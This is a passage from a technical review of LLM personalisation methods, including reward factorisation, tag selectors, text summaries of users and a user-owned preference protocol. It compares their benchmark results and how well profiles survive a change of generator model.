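The volunteers judged answers meant for themselves, but every personalised response had also been rewritten. A comparison with rewrites chosen using a stranger's weights would have shown how much of the 67% came from the volunteer's own weights.

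The comparison with written instructions is weaker. Each PRISM participant had written a system prompt, a standing instruction to the assistant. Responses that followed these prompts beat non-personalised ones in 61.9% of comparisons, while PReF's responses did so in 76.7% after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten. The test split held back a fifth of the users and pairs, but the users were simulations built from participants' profiles, and an LLM judge decided the wins. PReF's functions had also been fitted to a large set of choices by such simulations, an advantage the written prompts lacked. The result shows that ten well-chosen answers can identify a simulated user, but not that they describe a real person better than that person could.

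*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) later retrained PReF as a baseline on PersonalLLM, whose simulated users are mixtures of existing reward models, so reward factorisation should suit them perfectly. PReF correctly predicted 94.4% of choices for users in its training data but only 81.1% for new users, compared with 90.5% for an ordinary shared reward model. The new users' choices came from a fixed set, so PReF couldn't select its questions, which may explain part of the shortfall. The paper's own factorised model beat the shared one by 4.9 points on PersonalLLM but by only 1.7 on real people's choices in PRISM.

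Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that personal weights did not improve accuracy on real choices. They split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, then removed the deviation. On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 pairs each, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For 60 new users, learning personal weights from five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even 50 pairs brought no improvement. They found no gain on PRISM either. When they planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect a strong preference when one exists. They also traced the high published accuracy of LoRe, a related factorisation method, to a formatting error that marked the rejected responses.

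Their base functions are linear scores on the frozen internal representations of one reward model, so they may have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences. The choice of responses probably matters too. Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteers saw rewrites that exaggerated a trait such as humour or formality, so their choices revealed their tastes. Ordinary answers from different models also differ in accuracy and in many other ways, which can hide a preference about style.

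### Unequal benefits and side effects

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, two of which do not personalise. It did not test PReF, but it did test the reward-model version of P-RLHF. The results show that personalising helps more when users disagree. On P-SOUPS, whose artificial users have opposed tastes, P-RLHF's reward model predicted 86% of choices, while a shared reward model predicted 49%. On summaries rated by five real annotators, who mostly agreed, the figures were 68% and 64%.

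Variational preference learning (VPL), another of the eight, uses an encoder to compress a user's labelled pairs into a latent vector and a decoder to score responses with it. VPL came close to PReF in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on simulated users, at 80% against 83% after ten answers. But in Dong and colleagues' tests on PersonalLLM, it was only as accurate as the shared reward model for all eight users.

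One of those eight users disagreed with the majority two times out of three. The table shows how differently the methods treated this user.

| Accuracy on PersonalLLM (%) | Seven other users | Minority user |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 58–86 | 35 |
| P-RLHF's reward model | 83–95 | 57 |
| Separate reward model per user | 73–89 | 71 |

The method with the best average performed only slightly better than chance for the minority user. A separate model did better because it learned nothing from the other users, but it needs far more data per person. PReF could have the same problem as the first method because it learns its reward functions from pooled choices, and if none of those functions measures a user's taste, no set of weights can express it.

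Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. Their original reward model ranked the safer response first in 92% of cases. Fine-tuning a separate copy for each P-SOUPS user lowered this to 82%. A single model fine-tuned on everyone's choices did worse, scoring 70% on safety and 58% on reasoning, compared with reasoning scores of 84% for the original and 77% for the separate copies. The losses therefore seem to come from training on these preferences rather than from personalising, which reduced them.

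Studies from 2026 used stored text as the profile and evaluated generated responses instead of reward scores. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), assistants with harmless memories of a user complied with more harmful requests than assistants without memory. The effect was largest for systems that stored detailed episodes and smallest for one that stored abstract summaries. In *CASTLE* (2026), by contrast, structured student profiles raised average safety scores in all six models tested. The two results are compatible because CASTLE measures whether an answer is safe for a particular student, which is hard to assess without information about that student.

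*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a further problem, which safety tests miss. Across model families, user profiles led models to leave out useful options, and the missing options differed between groups of users. The size of these effects varies with the generating model, so a provider that carries profiles over to a new model would need to measure the effects again.

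### Replacing the generator

PReF's weights refer to the base functions, not the generator. If a provider replaces GPT-4o but keeps the small reward network, the weights 0.8 and −0.5 keep their meaning. A user who moves to a competitor can keep using them only if the competitor runs the same network.

It must also be possible to steer the new generator with an outside reward. Shenfeld and colleagues steered both a commercial model and an open one, but they trained separate functions and weights for each, so they never moved a profile from one to the other. Best-of-N should work with any generator that returns text, provided its candidates differ enough for the reward to separate them. Value-augmented sampling would probably need a new estimate, because the expected reward of a half-written response depends on how the generator tends to finish it.

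The least certain part is whether the old functions still score the new generator's responses correctly. Shenfeld and colleagues trained them largely on text from GPT-4o or Qwen 2.5 7B and then steered the same models or close relatives, so their experiments did not test this. Eldagla and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They had two language models write contrasting examples of six qualities and used each model's examples to locate each quality as a direction in the reward model's internal space. The average cosine between the two models' directions was 0.67, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.95 between two halves of one model's examples. The cosine was 0.93 for formatting but −0.25 for repetition, so a linear score that penalised repetition in one model's text could reward it in the other's.

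A provider could retrain the functions on the new generator's responses, but then the old weights may lose their meaning. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$\lambda^\top\phi=(\lambda^\top R^{-1})(R\phi)$$

so the functions $R\phi$ with suitably changed weights predict exactly the same choices as $\phi$ with the old ones. The penalty on large weights limits their size but doesn't rule out a rotation. In the simplest case, retraining returns the two functions from the example in reverse order, with length first. The user's old weights now reward length and penalise sources, and the predicted chance that she picks the three lines falls from 83% to 14%.

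Nobody has tested how much PReF's functions change in practice, and starting from the same table of choices may keep them fairly stable. In any case, a provider that kept her 15 answers can repair her weights in moments by rerunning the regression. One that deleted them could score a common set of responses with both versions of the functions and estimate $R$, which has only 64 entries for eight functions. This works only to the extent that the new functions still measure the same qualities.

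Fixing the functions in advance avoids the problem. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers a user's weights on a given list of reward functions and uses them to blend adapters, one trained for each function. The adapters are all tied to the same base model, so a provider that changes the base model must retrain them but can keep the user's weights.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) goes further by attaching the weights to written instructions. Its tutor chooses among six teaching styles, each with its own prompt. A student's profile consists of a weight for each style and one for how closely the student's choices follow another model's rating of which style suits the question. The system scores the styles before the generator writes anything, so a new generator's text cannot distort the scores.

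In 24-question sessions with simulated students, this removed 44 to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing randomly chosen styles. Puech and colleagues used one generator for all the answers. If another model replaced it, the weights would still refer to the same six prompts, but the new model might respond to the worked-examples prompt with a different kind of lesson.

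## PREMIUM: a user as tags chosen by a small external network

PReF's weights are useful only to a system that runs the same reward network. PREMIUM, a 2025 preprint by Sun, Feng, Liu and You, also places a small network outside the generator, but this one outputs words. For each request, it picks a few tags from a fixed library, and the generator writes its response from the request and the tags.

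Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) describe PREMIUM in *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization*, which introduces their own rival selector, PURPLE. They give Investment, Bakery and Comedy as typical tags. They outline how the network learns but don't give its update rule or results, so the example round below uses a standard rule and invented numbers.

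### One round with three tag sets

A woman who owns a bakery asks for a podcast for her drive to work. The network proposes three tag sets, the generator writes one response from each, and she picks the response she likes best. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, turns the network's scores $s_k$ into the chance that she picks each response:

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

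She picks the response that the network had ranked last. The simplest update raises the winning set's score by $1-P(k)$ and lowers each other score by its own $P(k)$, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

| Tag set | The response recommends | Score before | Chance before | Score after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | a stand-up show | 1.00 | 51% | 0.49 | 32% |
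| Investment | a daily markets briefing | 0.50 | 31% | 0.19 | 24% |
| Bakery, Investment | a series on small food businesses | 0.00 | 19% | 0.81 | 44% |

In practice, a network produces the scores, so the update changes the network's parameters and the scores for similar requests move too. Otherwise, learning would be too slow. A library of 100 tags contains 161,700 different sets of three, so singling out one set for a single request would take at least eleven three-way choices, even if the user never made a mistake.

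On this description, a tag set lasts for one request, while the trained network persists. The user can read the tags behind a particular response, but not the preferences stored in the network's parameters. A provider could run the network on a few hundred typical requests and count which tags it picks, producing a readable profile that the user could take elsewhere.

### The same tags with a new generator

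The network needs only the text of a request to choose tags, and any language model can read them, so PREMIUM could run with a new generator without conversion. It is less certain that the network would still choose well, because the user judged only the responses that one generator wrote from the tags, not the tags themselves.

Suppose a response is worth $a+b$ to the bakery owner, where $a$ is her interest in the subject and $b$ is how well the generator handles it. Her choices reveal only the sum. Suppose also that $a$ is 1.0 for comedy and 0.6 for business. The old generator keeps recommending comedy shows she has already heard, so $b$ is −0.8 for comedy and 0 for business. The network learns scores of 0.2 and 0.6 and puts business first, which is right for that generator. A new generator that knows more shows raises $b$ for comedy to 0. She would now prefer the comedy response 60% of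 the time, but the network still puts business first. The same could happen to the tutor that Puech and colleagues built, because their formula for how much a student likes a teaching style does not include the generator.

The user's further choices would correct PREMIUM's network, provided that it still offers comedy as a candidate. If it offers only its three highest-scoring tag sets, comedy may never appear again, so a provider would do well to widen the candidates for a while after changing the generator. Retraining on a log of old requests and winning tag sets would not help, because the log reflects the old generator's weaknesses. The old responses are better evidence, because a choice between two texts still shows which one the user preferred, whichever model wrote them.

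A direct test would be to train the network on reactions to one generator, freeze it, and measure what share of its benefit remains with a second. Yuan and colleagues mention no such test for PREMIUM and did not run one on PURPLE, but their results give some idea of how much of the benefit could be lost by switching generators.

### How much a trained selector adds

PURPLE selects records from the user's history instead of tags. An off-the-shelf search model, Contriever, finds the 20 records most similar to the request, and PURPLE puts five of them in the prompt. Since their order matters, there are about 1.86 million possible lists. During training, PURPLE scores each record and uses the Plackett-Luce model to draw 32 lists, one record at a time. It then adjusts its scores to make the better-than-average lists more likely. Lists are judged by the probability the generator assigns, given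 the list, to the response the user wrote. Training therefore requires a generator whose probabilities are accessible, although the trained selector could send its records to a black-box model.

In each experiment, the model that wrote the responses also supplied this training signal. PURPLE's choices could therefore reflect that model, much as PREMIUM's could reflect the generator whose responses the user saw. But PURPLE had only a small advantage over plain similarity search. On the five tasks of the LaMP personalisation benchmark scored out of 100, it averaged 1.0 point higher with Phi-4-mini, 0.8 with Llama-3-8B and 0.5 with Llama-3-70B. A selector that lost everything it had learned about its generator might do no worse than similarity search, but one that had learned misleading patterns could do worse.

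Another selector in the same comparison, ICR, uses the attention patterns of Llama-3-8B to select records. Yuan and colleagues tested it with Llama-3-8B and the two other generators. Compared with similarity search, its average score was 0.1 points higher on Llama-3-8B, 0.1 higher on Llama-3-70B and 0.2 lower on Phi-4-mini. ICR's selections therefore show no clear advantage on the model used to make them. This is only mild reassurance about PREMIUM, because ICR was not trained on reactions to a generator's responses.

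The way the records reach the generator can matter more. REPLUG, an older method, gives the generator one record at a time and blends the results. In paraphrasing tweets in the user's style, it beat PURPLE by 3.2 points with Phi-4-mini but trailed it by 2.1 with Llama-3-8B and 5.2 with Llama-3-70B. A provider that chose REPLUG because of the Phi-4-mini result would have been better off with PURPLE after upgrading to either Llama model, even though the users' histories had not changed.

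### Topics and style

Yuan and colleagues object to PREMIUM's tags because the tags are fixed and describe topics. They argue that a suitable set is easy to find for labelling films, but generally not for open-ended writing. Tone, style and word choice are hard to capture with fixed tags, and they think a user's past writing reflects these qualities more naturally.

The objection applies more to the library than to the loop. A library could include Concise and Cites Sources, which would suit the user who wants short answers with sources, and the tags Spohn and colleagues tested already name styles. But somebody has to think of each tag in advance, and a tag such as Informal covers many different ways of writing.

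The objection is also an argument that Yuan and colleagues did not test. They left PREMIUM out of their experiments because it needs live feedback from users, and they had only stored histories. In their human evaluation, people judged 250 pairs of tweet paraphrases and found PURPLE's closer to the user's persona 57.2% of the time. The other paraphrase in each pair used records chosen by ICR, so the result does not compare history with tags.

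One example shows how a user's style can get lost even when the history is available. The user's tweet about a missed lesson has "maths", "whos" and "takeing", while PURPLE's version has "math" and perfect spelling. PURPLE's version kept the meaning, which ICR's reversed, but a tag for school subjects might have matched the user's voice just as well.

### Selecting before and after the generator writes

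PREMIUM and PURPLE both choose what goes into the prompt. *MoF* (Park, 2026) builds on HYDRA, a 2024 system for black-box models that also chooses among finished responses. HYDRA's reranker picks records from the user's history, the generator writes several candidates, and an adapter scores them and returns the best. HYDRA gives each user a separate scoring head, a small final layer on top of a shared network, so it must fit a new head for each new user.

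MoF (mixture of facets) replaces the personal heads with a fixed number of shared ones. A router computes each head's weight from the user's history, so adding a user requires no training. The provider also doesn't have to store parameters for each user, as HYDRA requires, because it can recompute the weights from the stored history.

Park tested both systems on LaMP, training on 100 users and testing on 50 others, and averaged three runs.

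| System | Film-tagging accuracy (%) | Average error in product ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 42.0 | 0.500 |
| Four records found by text search | 54.7 | 0.440 |
| HYDRA | 59.3 | 0.393 |
| MoF, reranker only | 60.0 | 0.407 |
| MoF, adapter only | 46.7 | 0.327 |
| MoF, both | 62.7 | 0.300 |

The samples are small. If each test user contributed one film, as the figures suggest, MoF beat HYDRA by only five films out of 150. The differences between the two halves of MoF are larger. Choosing the records accounts for most of the gain in film tagging, while most of the gain in ratings comes from choosing among the responses.

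After a model swap, the reranker still outputs text from the user's history, which the new generator can use as well as the old one could. The adapter, however, has to score text written by the new generator, so it faces the same risk as PReF's reward functions. A provider could therefore expect film tagging to survive a swap better than rating prediction, though this is an inference from the design, not a test result.

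### Factors chosen afresh for each request

*PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a fixed library, but its entries are much broader than PREMIUM's topics. The library has 13 factors, each describing a way a response can fit a person. For example, Schema Congruence is whether an explanation fits what the user already knows, and Constraint Consistency is whether it stays within the user's practical limits.

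To build the library, Su and colleagues had a language model read 66,018 examples, each with a user's history, a request and a personalised response, and explain why the response suited the user. They grouped the resulting 186,253 reasons into 38 clusters, then merged clusters that described the same thing.

For each new request, the generator chooses the relevant factors by a leave-one-out test. With all 13 factors in the prompt, it writes a judgement of which ones are relevant and a draft response. The system then removes one factor at a time and measures how much less likely the same text becomes. If $y$ is the judgement or the draft, $T$ is the full prompt and $T_{\setminus f}$ is the prompt without factor $f$, the influence of that factor is

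$$\Delta_f=\max\big(0,\ \log p(y\mid T)-\log p(y\mid T_{\setminus f})\big)$$

Suppose the draft's log-probability is −120. If removing Cognitive Load lowers it to −126, that factor has an influence of 6. If removing Identity Belonging raises it to −119, its influence is 0. The system rescales the influences on the judgement and on the draft, combines them, and keeps the strongest factors for the final prompt. With 13 factors and two texts, this takes 26 extra scoring passes per request. For black-box models that do not reveal probabilities, a simpler version uses a prompt to request the relevant factors directly.

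Su and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. It scored best on every metric they report, ahead of plain retrieval from the user's history and of the same factors without selection. Two of the four benchmarks had also supplied training examples for the library.

All four models use the same 13 factors, so the same library works with each of them without being rebuilt. Selection starts again with every request, so selections made for an old generator don't affect a new one. This is an advantage over PREMIUM's trained network.

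However, the factors contain nothing about any particular user. Expressive Style Consistency is an instruction to match the user's style, which the generator must infer from records retrieved from her history. Without that history, the 13 factors would give another system no profile of her, whereas a PREMIUM user could take a short list of tags to another system and still have a rough profile.

Researchers at Amazon, including Wang, Tripathi and Sensoy, propose an intermediate approach for systems that recommend content. A personal agent writes the user's preferences as separate items in ordinary language, which she can read and edit, and learns a weight for each item's importance. The agent learns the profile locally, under her control, so she does not depend on one provider's record of her clicks. Another model could read an item such as "likes dry comedy" without any preparation. The item's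 weight deserves more caution, because an agent that has seen her react to only one recommender cannot easily separate her interest in comedy from the effect of which comedies that recommender showed her.

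## AlignXplore+: one text summary for several tasks and models

AlignXplore+ stores everything it infers about a user as a short paragraph of text. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained it from Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*. It reads a record of the user's choices and writes the paragraph. A second model then uses the paragraph to recommend a news article, pick the response the user would prefer, or write a response.

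Like Chen and colleagues in POPI, Liu and colleagues prefer text to vectors because any language model can read it. They add that users can check and correct a text summary, and that it can be reused for other tasks. For example, a music service could use a summary based on years of film viewing. They therefore call text a universal interface, which is a stronger claim than generator-transferability because the latter covers only a change of generator.

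### Updating the summary

Each interaction is a preference pair together with its context, such as the user's message. The two items need not be responses: for news, they might be an article she clicked and one she ignored, with no context. If $P^{k_1}$ is the summary at time $k_1$ and $H^{[k_1,k_2)}$ holds the interactions since then, AlignXplore+, written $\pi_\theta$, produces the new summary from these two alone:

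$$P^{k_2}\sim\pi_\theta\big(\cdot\mid P^{k_1},H^{[k_1,k_2)}\big)$$

A provider can therefore delete old interactions once it has summarised them, and each update doesn't need more computation as the history grows. But if the summary leaves out a preference, the system loses that preference until the user shows it again.

### Summaries that explain later choices

Liu and colleagues found that when a model simply summarises a user's history, the result is often generic or fixed on a single interest. They therefore built their training examples around choices the user made later. Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of AlignXplore+, receives an early part of the history and the two options in one later choice, but not which option the user chose. It then summarises the preferences relevant to that choice. The pipeline repeats this for up to five later choices per user.

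Next, Qwen3-32B predicts each choice from its summary, and the pipeline discards every summary that leads to a wrong prediction. If at least three remain, Qwen3-32B merges them. The pipeline keeps the merged summary only if it leads to correct predictions for at least 80% of the later choices. In the running example, one later choice might be between a three-line answer and a page-long one, and another between an answer with sources and one without. Merging their summaries would give "short answers with sources".

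The later choices must also be predictable. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned on users' choices, must assign a probability of at least 0.9 to the option the user chose. This filters out accidental clicks but also choices that break the usual pattern, so AlignXplore+'s data probably includes too few unusual tastes.

This produced 540,716 examples for fine-tuning. Nearly all came from Amazon book data and MIND, a dataset of news clicks, and only 9,258 came from AlignX, a collection of forum discussions. A second stage, reinforcement learning, used 112,161 cases, 63% of them from AlignX.

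To choose those cases, Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and the original model gave to the user's actual choice. They define learning potential as the log of the ratio of the first probability to the second. If the fine-tuned model gives 0.99, the learning potential is $\log(0.99/0.50)=0.68$ when the original gives 0.50, but only 0.04 when the original gives 0.95. A high value marks a choice that can be predicted from the user's history, but only after fine-tuning. Among the high-scoring cases, they kept those from Amazon where the fine-tuned model's probability was between 0.50 and 0.90, those from AlignX where it was at least 0.98, and those from MIND where it was at least 0.99.

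In a trial with a tenth of the data, using the two selection procedures together instead of random sampling raised accuracy on AlignX from 65.4% to 67.8%. On recommendation, the gain was about a point or less.

### Credit for later summaries

In each reinforcement learning case, AlignXplore+ writes four summaries of the early history. The system picks one of them at random, and AlignXplore+ writes four updates of it using the later history. A summary's immediate reward is the probability that another model, $M$, gives to the user's actual choice after reading it:

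$$r(P)=p_M(p\succ n\mid P,c)$$

Here $p$ is the item she chose, $n$ the one she passed over and $c$ the context. An early summary also earns credit for its updates:

$$R(P^{k_1})=r(P^{k_1})+\gamma\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r(P_j^{k_2})$$

$G$ is the number of updates, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much they count. Take $\gamma=0.5$ and two updates, with invented rewards. The early summary "wants short answers with sources" earns 0.70, and its updates earn 0.90 and 0.80:

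$$R=0.70+0.5\cdot\frac{0.90+0.80}{2}=1.125$$

A rival summary, "wants short answers about tax", scores 0.80 because the user's next question happens to be about tax. When she moves on to other subjects, its updates score only 0.60 and 0.50, for a total of 1.075. The summary that stays useful therefore has the higher cumulative reward, even though the rival's immediate reward is higher.

This comparison needs updates of both summaries, but training updates only one of every four early summaries. The published formula doesn't specify what bonus, if any, the other three receive. Training scores each summary against the average of its group, so a bonus shared by all four would cancel out. A bonus for the updated summary alone would often raise its score above the others merely because the system had picked it. Better summaries would still receive larger bonuses over many cases, but the training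 signal would be noisy.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the credit for updates. Averaged over eight benchmarks, it scored 1.2 points lower when it updated a summary and 0.9 points lower when it read the whole history at once. Most of the benefit of the credit therefore remains when the model has no summary to update.

Which model $M$ is matters for the transfer tests, because AlignXplore+ could have learned to write specifically for it. Liu and colleagues describe $M$ only as a powerful downstream model. Every model they name in the training pipeline belongs to the Qwen family, so $M$ probably does too.

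### Results with the default model

The nine benchmarks come from seven datasets, with P-SOUPS supplying three benchmarks. Three of the nine test recommendation, five test the choice of a response, and one, HiCUPID, tests writing. Since the model that receives the summary mostly picks from given options, "reader" describes it better than "generator". The default reader was Qwen3-8B.

The reader averaged 75.10% with AlignXplore+'s summaries, 4.2 points more than with summaries by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. With summaries by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, it averaged 73.58%. But half of the lead over GPT-OSS-20B comes from results on AlignX, a dataset AlignXplore+ had trained on.

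The untrained Qwen3-8B is a stricter comparison. Its summaries averaged 72.12%, so training added 3.0 points overall. The gain was 6.4 points on the three datasets that supplied training data and 1.3 on the six other benchmarks. Scores fell by about a point on the style and expertise parts of P-SOUPS.

### The same summaries with two other readers

To test transfer between models, Liu and colleagues gave the summaries to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B without further training. If $M$ is a Qwen model, only GPT-OSS-20B comes from a different model family. They also gave both models the raw history. They had trained AlignXplore+ on the first three datasets in the table.

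| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: raw history | Summary by Qwen3-8B | Summary by AlignXplore+ | GPT-OSS-20B: raw history | Summary by Qwen3-8B | Summary by AlignXplore+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND (news) | 52.6 | 63.4 | 68.1 | 63.9 | 67.0 | 73.4 |
| Amazon (books) | 67.8 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 89.0 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| AlignX (forum posts) | 53.0 | 60.5 | 73.9 | 68.5 | 52.2 | 69.9 |
| MovieLens (films) | 91.3 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 85.3 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
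| P-SOUPS, informativeness | 50.8 | 64.1 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 69.9 | 74.3 |
| P-SOUPS, style | 40.2 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| P-SOUPS, expertise | 51.3 | 72.8 | 74.3 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| PersonaMem (dialogues) | 40.8 | 60.6 | 60.2 | 21.9 | 60.4 | 65.6 |

Training still improved the summaries when a different model read them. On these eight benchmarks, AlignXplore+'s summaries beat the untrained model's by 3.1 points with the original reader, 3.1 with Qwen2.5-7B and 4.5 with GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B is not a Qwen model, so its larger gain suggests that AlignXplore+ did not mainly learn to suit Qwen readers. GPT-OSS-20B also did 4.4 points better with AlignXplore+'s summaries than with its own.

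With Qwen2.5-7B, however, AlignXplore+ brought no clear improvement on films, style or dialogues. Liu and colleagues report 0.76 points as the smallest gain in this test, but that figure is based on a film score of 73.2 for the untrained model. Their detailed results give that score as 74.2, which turns the gain into a loss of 0.2 points.

The raw history is also text, so any model with a large enough context window can read it. GPT-OSS-20B did better with the raw history than with AlignXplore+'s summary on five of the eight benchmarks. It scored only 21.9% on PersonaMem, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Without that benchmark, it averaged 79.2% with the history and 78.0% with the summary. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the summary on everything except films, where it scored 17 points lower than with the history. A summary seems to help weaker models that can't find the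 pattern in a long history, whereas stronger models can use details that the summary omits. The evidence for using text is therefore stronger than the evidence for condensing it into a single paragraph, although the paragraph is shorter and exposes less of what the user did.

### Readable by all, used differently by each

Every reader model can use the same summary, but it doesn't help them all equally. On the style benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 86.3% with AlignXplore+'s summaries, GPT-OSS-20B 83.2% and Qwen2.5-7B 73.7%. Equal scores would not prove that the models behave the same way. Two models that each pick correctly between two options 75% of the time could disagree on half the questions, if they never erred on the same one. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the models agreed.

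A summary can also lower a model's score. On AlignX, GPT-OSS-20B scored 68.5% with the raw history but 52.2%, hardly better than guessing, with summaries written by the untrained Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B itself scored 62.7% with the same summaries.

The only writing benchmark, HiCUPID, used the default reader alone, so none of the tests with a new reader involved writing. Turning "short" into the right length is harder than recognising the shorter of two drafts. The results therefore support moving a summary to a new model that ranks or selects, but they largely don't test whether a new model can use the summary to write for the user.

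### One profile for every task

In a follow-up, four of the same researchers found that a full profile can distract the model that reads it. The paper, *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), introduces AlignXada, which rewrites a general profile for each task without changing any model's parameters. One model rewrites the profile, following written instructions on what to keep. Another revises the instructions based on the reading model's performance on 20 examples. After five rounds, the system keeps the instructions that worked best on a separate set of users.

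The tests of AlignXada covered 13 tasks and three reader models. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the original profiles, each from the merged histories of two compatible people. The rewritten profiles used 22.8% of the original tokens and raised scores in 33 of the 39 combinations of task and reader. The average gain across all 39 was 3.8 points. Some of the distraction in the original profiles came from the merging itself, and the average gains on two sets of unmerged histories were smaller, at 1.3 and 1.7 points.

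The effect of rewriting depended on the model reading the text. On professional emails, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy by 12.5 points but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 1.5 and GPT-5-mini's by 0.7. The two losses are too small to mean much, but the gap between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the other two is large. After switching models, a provider could keep the general profile as a master copy and relearn only the instructions, which would take far less compute than retraining user vectors, but the text that reaches the generator would no longer be model-independent.

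### Transfer between domains

The music service example requires one person's history in two domains. Liu and colleagues lacked such data for the AlignXplore+ paper, so they paired different people. They used an embedding model to find the 1,000 most similar pairs of users across MIND and AlignX, then predicted each person's choices from a summary of the other's history.

Summaries of forum discussions predicted news clicks with 74.9% accuracy, against 57.9% for the untrained model's summaries. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 14 points, which would make the accuracy 71.9%.) Summaries of news clicks predicted choices between forum posts with 51.1% accuracy, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to a click on a headline revealing less than a choice between two arguments.

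Both figures for news are higher than the 71.4% that AlignXplore+ reached on MIND from people's own news histories. The samples differ, but a stranger's summary could hardly do this well by capturing individual taste, so it more likely captured a subject that both people follow, such as American politics. The test shows that a summary can carry broad interests into another domain, but it is still unclear whether it can also carry the differences between people who share those interests.

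### Histories without rejections

Many services record what a user liked but not what she turned down. To imitate this, Liu and colleagues removed the rejected items from the histories. Recommendation accuracy changed little for news and books but rose from 75.8% to 83.6% for films, perhaps because people pass over many films they would enjoy. Choosing responses, however, became much harder.

| Accuracy with AlignXplore+'s summaries (%) | With rejected items | Without | Lead over untrained Qwen3-8B, without |
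|---|---|---|---|
| AlignX | 75.0 | 63.8 | +5.4 |
| P-SOUPS, informativeness | 78.1 | 59.3 | +5.2 |
| P-SOUPS, style | 86.3 | 79.7 | −2.5 |
| P-SOUPS, expertise | 82.5 | 64.2 | −4.8 |

If the record shows only that the user liked a three-line answer with a source, she may have liked the length, the source or the subject. The page-long answer she rejected narrows down the reason. A user who can choose what to export from an old provider should therefore include the answers she rejected.

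### What rewriting does to an old preference

The streaming test splits each history in half. AlignXplore+ summarises the first half, then updates the summary with the second. Its average fell from 75.10% to 73.17%, with the largest losses on style (6.0 points), expertise (4.0) and PersonaMem (3.5). The untrained Qwen3-8B lost only 0.9 points on average, so training AlignXplore+ for updates did not make it lose less than the untrained model, although its updated summaries were still better.

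Liu and colleagues print the summaries for one user, based on 16 choices he made in a political forum. In the first eight, he preferred a joke about a misprinted date on a campaign website to another joke, and also chose a complaint about people who excuse neo-Nazi violence. The first summary describes him as avoiding humour, the updated one describes a strong aversion to it, and both omit the complaint. When AlignXplore+ read all 16 choices at once, without the rejected items, it recorded his objection to excusing extremists and described him as comfortable with sarcasm about Trump. Leaving out the rejected items may explain part of the difference, since many of them were jokes. Still, the example shows how an update can strengthen a doubtful inference once the model no longer sees the evidence against it.

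Even a single summary can lose much of the evidence about a user's preferences. Liu and colleagues audited the AlignXada profiles and found that the general ones contained only 34.0% of the preference evidence that the benchmark's questions relied on. Rewriting them for a task reduced this to 30.2%, so most of the loss had happened before AlignXada began.

Testing one update shows little about what a profile would retain if a provider revised it every week. If each revision had a 95% chance of keeping a preference that the user never showed again, the chance that it survived 20 revisions would be 36%. A taste for short answers comes up constantly, so later revisions could pick it up again, but a request never to suggest alcohol might come up once a year. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well AlignXplore+ handles very long histories. A direct test would be to include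 such a request early in a history and count the updates until it disappeared from the profile.

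## The Human Context Protocol: a preference store owned by the user

AlignXplore+ produces a paragraph that any language model can read, but the paragraph stays with whichever provider runs the system. The proposed Human Context Protocol (HCP) would keep such text in a store that the user owns and that AI systems query with her permission. Shah, South and colleagues (2025) presented it with a working prototype in *Robust AI Personalization Controls*. A later version, *Position*, is a position paper at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Position papers argue for a course of action and need not report experiments. HCP is also part of *Loyal Agents*, a joint project of Stanford Digital Economy Lab and the American organisation Consumer Reports that aims to make AI agents act for the consumer rather than for a vendor or platform.

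In *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, Shah, South and colleagues object that most personalisation today relies on providers who infer what people want from their behaviour, keep the results on their own systems, and give users little control over them. With the Human Context Protocol (HCP), users would state their preferences in ordinary language. Its three design principles are storage in natural language, sharing within a limited scope, and strong authentication with access that the user can revoke.

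The Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Amazon Web Services and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) organised a workshop in March 2026 that led to a more detailed design. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) also makes an economic case for the protocol. A personalised service combines knowledge of a person with an algorithm that reasons about that knowledge. For decades the algorithm was the scarce part, but general-purpose models can now interpret a calendar, a medical note or a list of purchases, so the knowledge is now the scarce part. If a few model providers accumulate it, users will find it harder to leave them.

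### One request, step by step

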